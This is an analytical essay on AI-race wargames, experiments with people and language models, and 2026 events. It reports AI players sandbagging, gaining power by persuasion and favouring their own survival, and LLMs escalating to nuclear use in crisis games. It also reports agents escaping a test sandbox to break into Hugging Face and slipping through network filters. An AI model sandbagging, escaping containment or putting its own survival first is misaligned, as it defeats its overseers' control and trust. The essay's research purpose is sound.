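In Green's Panalba case, as in the RAND exercises, the role-players faced no opponent. They played a company's board, and most groups reached the real board's decision, so the format may give a fair idea of what a committee would recommend after a particular briefing. But a race between the United States and China is a conflict between opposing parties, the kind in which Green's role-players had their advantage over game theorists.

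RAND could keep most of the format's advantages by having a second committee play China's leadership in another room and passing its decisions to the first committee between turns. Giving both groups the same technical briefing would reveal any difference in their beliefs about first-mover advantage or safety. Americans would probably play the Chinese roles, leading to the same problems as in the Sigma games. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, instead used an AI agent to play Beijing in the exercise described in *Red Kraken*. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, and members of two House committees played Washington.

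## The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop, runs a tabletop exercise in which one person plays China and another plays the AI systems themselves. RAND's exercises have neither role. Intelligence Rising has a Chinese government, but nobody makes decisions for its AI systems.

The project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it released in April 2025. In the story, AI systems take over more and more AI research while the United States and China race, and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, summarizes the story's turning point in *AI 2027 Dwarkesh's Podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott*. In mid-2027, researchers find hints that the leading AI is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. Everyone dies if the researchers only patch the problem,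 but humanity survives if they go back and rebuild the AI more carefully.

### How a game runs

The AI Futures Project has run the exercise more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. It takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Past players include congressional staff, journalists, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the project's appeal for a software developer, lists the US president, China and the head of the leading AI company as example roles.

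The exercise begins in April 2027 of the scenario. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than any person. China is close behind and has stolen the system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so it can run its own copy. Research is speeding up in both countries.

The organizers start the exercise at this point because they consider it the last one in their scenario that is close to a robust prediction. They think major government intervention is unlikely before AI can do a research engineer's job, and that no AI company will soon be secure enough to keep China out. After that point, they expect governments to consider extreme moves.

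In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, published in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in June 2025, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler describes a game he attended with about a dozen people. Two people played the president and his chief of staff, and one man played the entire AI safety community. A facilitator from the *AI 2027* team guided the game, and AI improved at the pace of that scenario. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. At the scenario's pace, superintelligence is only about nine months away when play begins, so a group may have just three or four rounds to prevent it.

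Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values. He got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Other rolls can produce an AI that shares human goals, or one with a mixture of good and bad goals. Adler pointed out that because he is not a superintelligence, his plans were probably all worse than a real one's. The facilitator can err in the other direction by letting the AI's plans succeed too easily.

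### Racing and slowing down

The players seldom stop the race. According to the AI Futures Project, most games end with superintelligence, and sometimes the governments are so passive that the leading company ends up with the power. Every game has included cyberattacks. In some, China invades Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a world war. According to the episode notes for The Win-Win Podcast's *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025), an interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, many games end with one person taking over the world. Neither the project nor the episode notes give counts for these outcomes.

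After a tabletop game of this kind, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI 92 Behind the Curve* that players were drawn even more strongly than he had realized to trusting the AIs and accepting that everyone was lost if the AIs were misaligned. Players under pressure from a rival have little time to do anything else.

In at least two games, the AI player slowed AI development. In one, the AIs were all misaligned and refused to build more powerful successors because they doubted they could control them. In the other, which a player retold secondhand, the Western company's AI was on humanity's side, but none of the other players knew it. Whenever its developers tried to draw out its full abilities, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming. They were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. After the game, the person playing the AI explained that it had been ensuring a smooth transition.

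Abraham and colleagues' model cannot represent such moves, because AGI in the model is a prize that one country wins. Two anecdotes about people pretending to be AIs are very weak evidence of whether real systems would refuse to improve themselves. But the possibility is worth examining, and it raises a practical problem for developers, who in the second game could not tell a cautious AI from a dangerous one.

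### A cautious America and a cautious China

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, has played two versions of the exercise that differed mainly in which government was worried about AI. In the first, the US government was far more competent and more afraid of AI than Kwa expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and frightened one, the other human players behaved roughly as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

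Kwa attributes the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. If talks failed, it could expect to win the race at some risk of an AI takeover, so China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal in the first game, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not back it because they feared opposing Washington. In the second game, China asked for a pause but had little to offer an American government that was ahead and unafraid.

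A small extension of Abraham and colleagues' model shows how this works. Suppose first place is still worth 100 and second place 20, but the United States would win an all-out race 90 percent of the time. Each government has its own estimate of c, the harm from racing.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Both race** | 92 − c | 28 − c |
| **Both pause and share equally** | 60 | 60 |

China prefers the equal deal however great it thinks the danger is, but the United States prefers it only if it puts c above 32. An agreement on equal terms therefore depends only on how worried the United States is, as the country ahead in the race.

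The laggard could offer better terms, though. If the American government puts c at 10, racing is worth 82 to it, and it should accept any deal worth more than that. This would leave China with up to 38 of the 120 total, which is much better for China than a race it expects to end in disaster. But in Kwa's second game, China considered American dominance of AI as unacceptable as the risk of extinction, and a split of 82 to 38 looks a lot like dominance. The role as written may have ruled out the only deal the American government would have taken. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly by pressing for a deal early, and he wanted to try the game again.

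Changing one role is a good way to find out what an outcome depends on. Kwa's explanation can also be checked without the game, by asking how much computing power each country has and what its allies would do. The outcomes of two games prove very little, because if humans won half of all games regardless of which government was cautious, two games would still end differently half the time. The AI's goals may also have differed between the games, since they are drawn at random. Ten games, five of them with a cautious America, would be far more informative. If humans won five and it made no difference which government was cautious, the chance that they won exactly the five with a cautious America would be one in 252.

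The first game also assumed American caution. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, which covers law and national security, that one of the project's newer scenarios likewise assumes the government follows the project's recommendations. He defends this as "scenario scrutiny", since many ambitious plans for AI fail when someone games them out in detail. That is a reasonable test of whether a pause could work if Washington wanted one, but it cannot show whether Washington would.

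### An AI that exploits the rivalry

In Optimal China, the AI wanted power but accepted some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly looked for flagrant misbehavior, which the AI would have avoided anyway. The AIs gained influence largely by persuasion. Once they were capable enough, everyone who mattered needed AI advisers, and the AIs used each conflict between humans to advance their own aims. Kwa noticed that persuasion could corrupt even an obedient AI, if people who had been persuaded rewrote the rules it was supposed to follow.

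Kwa's game suggests a danger that the formal models of the race leave out. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the harm comes from hurried development, but in the game it also came from hostility between the players, which the AIs could exploit. If that is right, two hostile countries could be in danger even if both developed AI slowly.

How much weight this deserves depends on how persuasive real AI will be, and Kwa was not sure it would match the AI in the game. Mowshowitz likewise found that the outcome depended heavily on assumptions about the technology, especially about when abilities such as superhuman persuasion appear. The organizers make these assumptions, and the players cannot test them.

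### How the exercise and the scenario feed each other

The exercises and *AI 2027* have influenced each other. The AI Futures Project says that experience from more than a dozen games informed the scenario. The summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum lists wargames among the scenario's inputs, alongside extrapolated trends, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. The game now takes its starting point and rate of progress from the finished scenario, and a member of the scenario's team may judge the moves.

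The authors could count the same belief twice. Suppose they expect theft and a close race with China. They write these into the opening, the players respond with cyberattacks and crash programs, and the authors become more confident that AI development will involve both. Thirty such games would provide hardly more evidence than one.

The scenario's pace is also an assumption. Scott Alexander, who rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, gave only about a 20 percent chance that events would move that fast. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, expected a milestone similar to the superhuman coder around mid-2028, about a year later than in the game. An extra year before the crisis could matter a great deal, since governments might use it to negotiate or secure their laboratories.

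Outside players bring in ideas the authors lack, but the circle of players and supporters is small. Mowshowitz played the game, commented on the scenario before publication, and made the project his top choice when recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He disclosed all of this, and his praise may be deserved, but it is not independent.

To its credit, the project invites other people to run the exercise, and Kokotajlo has encouraged a commenter on Kwa's account to write a different starting scenario. The project also offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative to *AI 2027*. The most useful variation would be a series of games in which China has not stolen the weights, run by facilitators who had no part in the scenario. If those games also ended in a race, the starting scenario would be a less likely explanation for that outcome.

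### Complaints about hurried rulings

In a comment on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, one player wished he could trust the AI Futures exercise to respond accurately to creative strategies. It seemed to be limited by the time the game master had to make quick, improvised calls. The complaint applied equally to The Endgame, a similar game for about 40 people that its designer planned to present to AI executives. The player thought he had learned about as much from an hour and a half of The Endgame as from more than six hours of the AI Futures exercise.

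The problem is worse here than in most free-form games. An umpire in a RAND game could draw on some knowledge of what bombers or embassies can do, but a facilitator who has a minute or two to decide whether an AI could talk a general into disobeying orders has no comparable experience to draw on.

Readers have asked the project for the exercise's rules, and one who looked for them found "precious little mechanical information". The project wants to build an online version, which could help because language models would play the other characters and no facilitator would have to rush. It could also be run many times from the same starting point. But the models' judgments about what an AI can do would then replace the facilitator's, and somebody would still have to check them.

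### Exercises inside the AI companies

AI companies also rehearse crises, but outsiders know little about how they do it. In October 2026, *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) described Pentagon-style war games at the top laboratories. The article is based on an Axios report from earlier the same day, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), which supports a more modest claim.

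Curi reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately "gaming out" a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. She mentioned the Pentagon's war games only as a comparison. OpenAI confirmed that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which it does not regard as inevitable, but did not confirm that any of them involved a revolt. Anthropic declined to comment.

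OpenAI's description fits a guided discussion better than a game with opposing teams. Much of the planning Curi described is also closer to lobbying, since it focuses mainly on educating members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws politicians turn to after a disaster. The planners assume that Democrats would quickly try to shut down AI but run into difficulties, such as the economy's dependence on AI investment. A team playing Congress could test that assumption to some extent.

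Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major incident within six to twelve months. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, objects that cybersecurity policy has followed the same pattern for thirty years, with the press treating a frightening scenario as evidence of the threat. In 1964, Robert Levine made a similar complaint about crisis games. What the insiders have seen of their own systems may give them good grounds for their forecast, but a company's decision to rehearse a disaster does not make the disaster more likely.

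## A race experiment with people and with language models

In Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise, so much happens at once that it is hard to tell what made a player race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) used a much simpler race to get a clearer answer in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paid strangers to play a game with two moves and fixed payoffs, as in a formal model, and recorded their choices. A larger team, including both researchers, then had language models play the same race.

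### How the race worked

Participants played online in random pairs, each running a company in a race for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI. Each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. After each round they saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk. A race lasted at least five rounds. From then on, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine.

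Unsafe development also paid more in every round. The table gives a player's own points.

| Player's choice | If the rival is Safe | If the rival is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The company furthest ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied for the lead split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent chance of a setback.

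Only players who won or tied could have a setback. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries suffer the harm from hurried development, whichever one causes it. In this experiment, a reckless company can't hurt its rival, and coming second is safe. The experiment therefore resembles a company risking its own future more than one risking everyone's.

### What theory predicts

Suppose each player picks one kind of development and keeps to it. Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas then give these expected totals for a player:

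| Player, rival | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe, Safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Unsafe, Safe** | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| **Safe, Unsafe** | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| **Unsafe, Unsafe** | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

Two Safe players tie, so each gets half of the 100-point prize plus one point for each of nine rounds, for a total of 59. An Unsafe player facing a Safe one gets the whole prize plus 2.4 points for each of the nine rounds, for a total of 121.6 before allowing for a setback.

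With a maximum risk of 10 percent, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60 or 90 percent, the race is a coordination game like the one in the RAND model, since each player does best by matching the other and both are better off matching on Safe. The race would be a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum were between about 13 and 51 percent, and the experiment included no value in that range.

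The two coordination games require very different amounts of trust. With a 60 percent maximum, Safe is the better choice only for a player who thinks the rival is at least 68 percent likely to be Safe. With a 90 percent maximum, a 3 percent likelihood is enough. If people reasoned this way, they should have chosen Safe much more often in the 90 percent group.

### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data: that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their attitude to risk would predict their choices. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onward.

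Neither prediction came true. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups, and the sample was large enough to make a real difference of ten percentage points unlikely. To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers asked everyone beforehand to pick one of six gambles, from a sure 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

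In a third group, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This suggests that people responded to risk, though weakly. However, the three groups played one after another over more than a year, and their mix of nationalities differed. South Africans made up 23 percent of the 60 percent group, 43 percent of the 90 percent group and 69 percent of the 10 percent group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

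### Copying the rival

The best predictor of a player's choice in the main analysis was the rival's previous move. Its coefficient was 0.607 or 0.640, depending on whether the analysis also took account of the player's own first move. These coefficients measure changes in the logarithm of the odds. Since e^0.607 is 1.83 and e^0.640 is 1.90, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by nearly two. A player who was equally likely to choose either option after a Safe move would choose Unsafe about 65 percent of the time after an Unsafe one. (Strictly, this applies to a player whose own last move was Safe and whose position in the race was average.)

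Fernández Domingos and Han did not predict this result, and it is weaker in the type of analysis they had registered, which allows some pairs to be more inclined to Unsafe play than others throughout the race. In that analysis, the coefficient falls to 0.282, which multiplies the odds by only 1.3, and is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057). In races this short, allowing for differences between pairs can also hide part of a real effect, so the true effect may lie between the two estimates.

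The same data could provide a cleaner test of whether a rival's move causes the player's reply, by comparing players' second-round choices after Safe and Unsafe openings by the rival. Players were matched at random with strangers, and both made their first moves simultaneously, so the rival's first move can't be a reaction to the player.

If players do copy each other, openness can help or hurt. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend transparency and monitoring to reduce the pressure to match a rival's unsafe conduct. But their players could already see everything their rival did, and Unsafe play was still common. The verification Abraham and colleagues want would likewise show a country when its rival is not holding back.

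### Does falling behind make players reckless?

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker than the evidence for copying. Players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048), but the effect was not significant in another version that left out the player's first move (p = 0.113).

Even the significant result applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. That must have been the case in fewer than half of rounds, since players chose Unsafe more than half the time. Combining the coefficients from that version gives the results for other situations. If the player's own last move was Unsafe, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play, whatever the rival had done. If only the rival's last move was Unsafe, position made little difference.

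The experiment also can't show that competition caused the Unsafe play, because every player had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they kept the competition constant. A group of solo players with the same payoffs and risks, and a prize for reaching a fixed distance, would show how much Unsafe play remains without a rival.

Losing teams in Intelligence Rising often attacked the leader. In this experiment, players who fell behind could only speed up, and they did so inconsistently. The two results are compatible, because a small cash prize gives players much less reason to act desperately than the prospect of domination by a foreign power does.

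### Rebuilding the model around the players

After the first groups had played, the researchers saw that many people opened with Unsafe and then responded to what their rival did. The original model had not predicted this. Earlier models of AI races, including ones that Han had helped develop, often left out such a strategy. He and Fernández Domingos therefore built a new evolutionary model with four strategies:

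- **Always Safe**
- **Always Unsafe**
- **Conditionally Safe**, which starts Safe and then copies the rival's last move
- **Conditionally Antisocial Safe**, which starts Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move

In the model, simulated players race against one another. From time to time, a player compares its average payoff with another's and may copy that player's strategy. It is more likely to do so the more the other's payoff exceeds its own. Occasionally a player switches strategy at random. After many steps, strategies with high payoffs become common.

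When players respond strongly to payoffs, Always Unsafe prevails if the maximum risk is 10 percent, the Unsafe opening if it is 60 percent, and Conditionally Safe if it is 90 percent. Always Safe never does well, because a rival can beat it by choosing Unsafe once. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent maximum, the rival who does this wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

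Conditionally Safe succeeds at 90 percent because, against a rival who is always Unsafe, it stays half a step behind, never wins, and so never risks a setback. It earns 16.6 points on average, while two players who are always Unsafe get 6.8 each. Part of the model's apparent caution therefore reflects an advantage to losing, which exists only because a setback hurts the winner and not the other company.

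Here an experiment corrected a model. The players did something the modelers had left out, and the modelers could add it and work out what followed. Schelling expected games to help in this way, but he had in mind unforeseen moves. In this experiment, people used two permitted moves in an unforeseen order.

It is less clear how well the new model describes people. When simulated players respond strongly to payoffs, the model predicts that the three groups will play Unsafe about 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time, but people did so 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. To fit the data, the researchers had to make the simulated players respond very weakly to payoffs. In the fitted version, a player who meets someone earning 50 more points copies that player's strategy 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by pure chance.

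A model this noisy will come fairly close to the data almost automatically. If all four strategies were equally common, exactly half of all moves would be Unsafe, whatever the payoffs, because each strategy has a mirror image. The human rates are only a few percentage points higher.

The researchers also chose the strategies and fitted the model after seeing how people played, so the fit is not a test. The 10 percent group comes closer to a test, because they added it to check the updated model's prediction of a clearer difference at low risk. The prediction was correct, but most theories would predict that people take more chances when the danger is smaller. A more demanding test would be to publish predictions before running a race in which a setback hurts both players.

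In Abraham and colleagues' model, the threat of a grim-trigger strategy keeps an agreement in place, since one acceleration leads both countries to race for good. The people in this experiment seem to have reacted more mildly, becoming more likely but not certain to play Unsafe after a rival did. Milder reactions deter cheating less, but they also allow both sides to return to cooperation after a mistake.

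### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the rules of the race to seven language models and compared the models with the human players. Each model played against itself in 30 races. Most of the seven are small, fast versions with names like "nano" and "Flash-Lite", although the paper's subtitle calls them frontier systems.

To find out what the players were responding to, the researchers also trained a separate program for each group to predict a player's next choice. Each program used five facts: the player's last move, the rival's last move, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round. The last column shows how much of the prediction depended on the rival's last move.

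| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| **People** | **56%** | **48%** |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano's averages were close to people's, but the rival's last move, the best predictor of people's choices, hardly helped to predict the model's. Claude Sonnet 5 seemed to respond to its rival much as people did but chose Unsafe less than half as often. The weights given to each predictor are rough, because the program predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance.

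Claude Opus 5's high figure is misleading. The model chose Unsafe on nearly every decision at low risk and on almost none at high risk. The same model ran both companies, so the rival's last move only indicated whether the race was low-risk or high-risk. Its play, unlike people's, was close to the best strategy under the payoff table for a player who expects the rival to reason identically.

The human players also varied much more. When the researchers sorted all the races into 11 common patterns of play, people appeared in every one, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. This agrees with the literature review in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), which reports that language models often resemble people on average but become more deterministic as they become more capable. More capable models may therefore be worse stand-ins for a varied group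 of people, even if they play better.

Changing one line of the prompt, from the most cautious description of a company's executive to the most daring, raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the measured attitude to risk made almost no difference. Telling a model to play a bold Chinese leader or a careful American one may therefore decide the result in advance.

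Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game, but only with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that is not among the seven. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 percent of those that asked it to update the state of the race after a move. A model can therefore make legal moves and explain the rules while losing track of who is ahead, though this test does not show that Claude Opus 5 was confused. The story around the rules also affected play. When the game was presented as a technology race, Qwen never played Unsafe at any level of risk, while other stories with the same payoffs produced Unsafe rates of up to about 33 percent.

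### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, gave language models a much larger choice of moves. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear powers through invented crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then privately chose what it would actually do. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side was told.

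All three models readily used nuclear weapons, unlike most of the human players in the American games that Pauly studied.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly the game was going. The mildest move was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of choices.

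GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it held back and lost all four of its games against the other models. When the scenario set a final turn, it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack just before the end. This roughly fits the argument about repeated games, in which restraint loses its value when the opponent has no time left to respond. But the scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the two.

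The rules contributed to some of the most frightening results. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war. Both times it reached that level, it had picked a lower option and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. Gemini's single all-out attack was deliberate. The models' frequent deception also needs careful interpretation, because the rules required a public announcement and a private choice that did not have to match. Every game ended with a winner, usually by knockout, which may have given the models little reason to concede anything.

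In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found that changing a game's objective could start a nuclear war. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, set their own goals and could propose any move. The states avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

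They ran each version only a few times, so the contrast could be due to chance. It is still better evidence about the cause than another game with the same rules would be, because they changed one feature at a time. They also acknowledge that their game differs from Payne's in at least two ways, the absence of assigned goals and the freedom to invent moves, and that they don't know which one matters.

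Earlier experiments found escalation too. Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and their co-authors let language models run several nations, while another model described the consequences each day. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Payne describes another experiment, on a crisis between the United States and China, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts. Both groups faced the same crisis, so comparing them is more informative than comparing Payne's results with those of games from the 1960s.

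A model may also behave differently when it knows it is playing a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a nuclear crisis. While the test was being designed, several of them, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine took part once the question was presented as a move in an academic game. The high rates of nuclear use in such games may therefore overstate how often a model would recommend a strike to an official who asked directly.

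### The case for cheap games

Games with human players are expensive, and the right players are hard to get. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* points out that a general or a member of the National Security Council can rarely spare a day, and that Chinese or Russian players with government connections are even harder to find. It proposes using language models to generate the missing players. The designers of Intelligence Rising needed almost four years to run 43 games, but a computer could play that many overnight, with one rule changed in half of them.

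Running many games with language models at low cost would also address the old complaint that nobody can replicate a free-form game. But repeated games with one model are not independent. Suppose any two runs of the same model have a correlation of 0.5, relative to the full range of people who might hold power. By the standard formula, 100 runs then contain about as much information as two independent games. Extra runs measure that model's habits more precisely but reveal little more about anyone else's.

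Writing in War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie go further and call games played entirely by language models a "category error". They regard wargaming as a way to study how people think in a crisis, so researchers can only learn about the models from a game without people. Defense One (2025) published a similar warning about games that mix people and AI. People are good at reading other people but often misread machines, so replacing a human opponent with AI may turn a study of conflict into a study of how people deal with AI.

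These objections are convincing when researchers want to know what a president would do, but weaker when a government or company might consult a language model during a crisis. League and Dawson argue that such use is increasingly likely and that wargames therefore need to include AI. How AI systems behave is also part of what researchers study in a race to build advanced AI.

In *Shall We Play a Game?* (2025), Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, including the AI researcher Mark Riedl, raise a different problem. They think language models are approaching expert strategic planning, and call for research on safety and explainability in open-ended games because the models are becoming good enough to influence people. It is hard to learn from a skillful plan when nobody understands the player's reasons for it.

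Payne's records show that a model's written reasoning does not always explain its forecasts. His models wrote about 780,000 words of it, far more than human players usually leave behind. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might be hiding a real strike, but it still predicted only another threat, and GPT-5.2 attacked. Human players also ignore their own warnings, but a researcher can ask them afterward why they did.

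Cheap games with language models are most useful before expensive games with people. A designer could play a new scenario a few hundred times with several models, see which rules lead every player toward the same ending, and fix them before inviting officials. The models might also suggest moves the designer had missed, though their narrow range of play limits this. Using several models and asking each for unusual ideas would help.

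### Language models as adjudicators

Language models can also replace the control team. According to War Room (2026), a few seminars at the US Army War College have used them to speed up adjudication in tabletop-style exercises. This could help with the hurried rulings that players of the AI Futures exercise complained about, if the models' rulings are reasonably stable.

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested the stability of adjudicators' rulings with 378 player actions from nine games about AI agents that broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Scripts supplied the actions, so the players could not react to a ruling. For every action, the adjudicator set a target and a modifier, and the action succeeded if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reached the target. Epstein kept the rolls the same and changed only the adjudicator.

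In one example, a player claimed a 60 percent chance of success and rolled a 10. The rulebook set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was allowed to decide, it set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

Epstein then asked the same model to rule on the same actions again. The table shows how often the ruling changed between success and failure.

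| Adjudicator | Starting from the rulebook's target | Setting the target freely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Each game had 42 actions. At these rates, having Opus rule on them all again would change about one outcome per game if it started from the rulebook, and nearly seven if it ruled freely. Because players respond to earlier results, seven changes could easily lead to a different course of events. The share of outcomes that changed was only about three percentage points higher when one model replaced the other than when the same model was rerun, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference.

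A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The total number of successes rose by only eight, so the success rate alone would make the panel and the rulebook seem to nearly agree. One of the exercise's published findings rested on only 15 rulings, and every rerun changed how often it appeared.

Epstein measured whether rulings were consistent but not whether they were accurate. A rulebook gives the same answer every time even if the answer is wrong, and the rulebook in this exercise relied on the odds that players claimed for their own actions. Epstein is also affiliated with the Long Game Project, which produced the exercise, and he did not compare the models with human adjudicators. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising disagreed about important rulings too, but nobody has measured how often one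 of them would reverse a decision if asked again. With a language model, the organizers can rerun every ruling that decides an ending and publish how often the ending changes.

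## What games and models said, compared with events in 2025 and 2026

AI laboratories and the American government made enough decisions in 2026 to allow a first comparison with the AI games and formal models. Much of what happened in the games took place in the last stage of a race, when someone is about to build AGI or something stronger, and that stage has not arrived. But some patterns appeared from the early turns onward and can already be checked against those decisions.

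### Six statements and their tests

The first five statements in the table come from the 43 games of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied. Those games ended in July 2024, before any of the events below. The sixth statement comes from Abraham and colleagues' 2025 model of the race.

| Statement | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers do not delay the final system over safety | A company deploys radically transformative AI despite an unresolved warning | A company that has such a system holds it back |
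| Companies urge safety on governments but neglect it themselves | Appeals for action, with few resources for their own safeguards | Companies give up speed or staff for safety before an accident forces them to |
| Companies side with their own government | Military work, early access to models, joint plans | Companies refuse such work or help a rival state |
| Governments react late | Rules follow the harm they address | Rules are in force before the harm |
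| Players seldom give priority to audits | Governments leave audits out or put them off | Audits are among the first commitments |
| Countries speed up if the gain from pulling ahead exceeds the expected harm | Leaders who believe this refuse to slow down | Leaders who believe this slow down anyway |

Nobody registered these tests before the events, so a match between a game or model and what happened deserves less credit than a successful forecast. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also mostly described what players had done, which is a weaker claim than predicting what real companies would do.

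### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face. OpenAI announced a slowdown on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited the break-in and early evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

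The second pause followed an incident on September 20. An agent in training was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped that training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system further. A Chinese newspaper article, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), adds that OpenAI would replace the affected run with a new one, and that ChatGPT and the company's public API kept working during the pause.

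Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the suspension lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, but that count starts from the incident. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the decision to halt development came on or just after September 25, so the wider pause lasted about six days.

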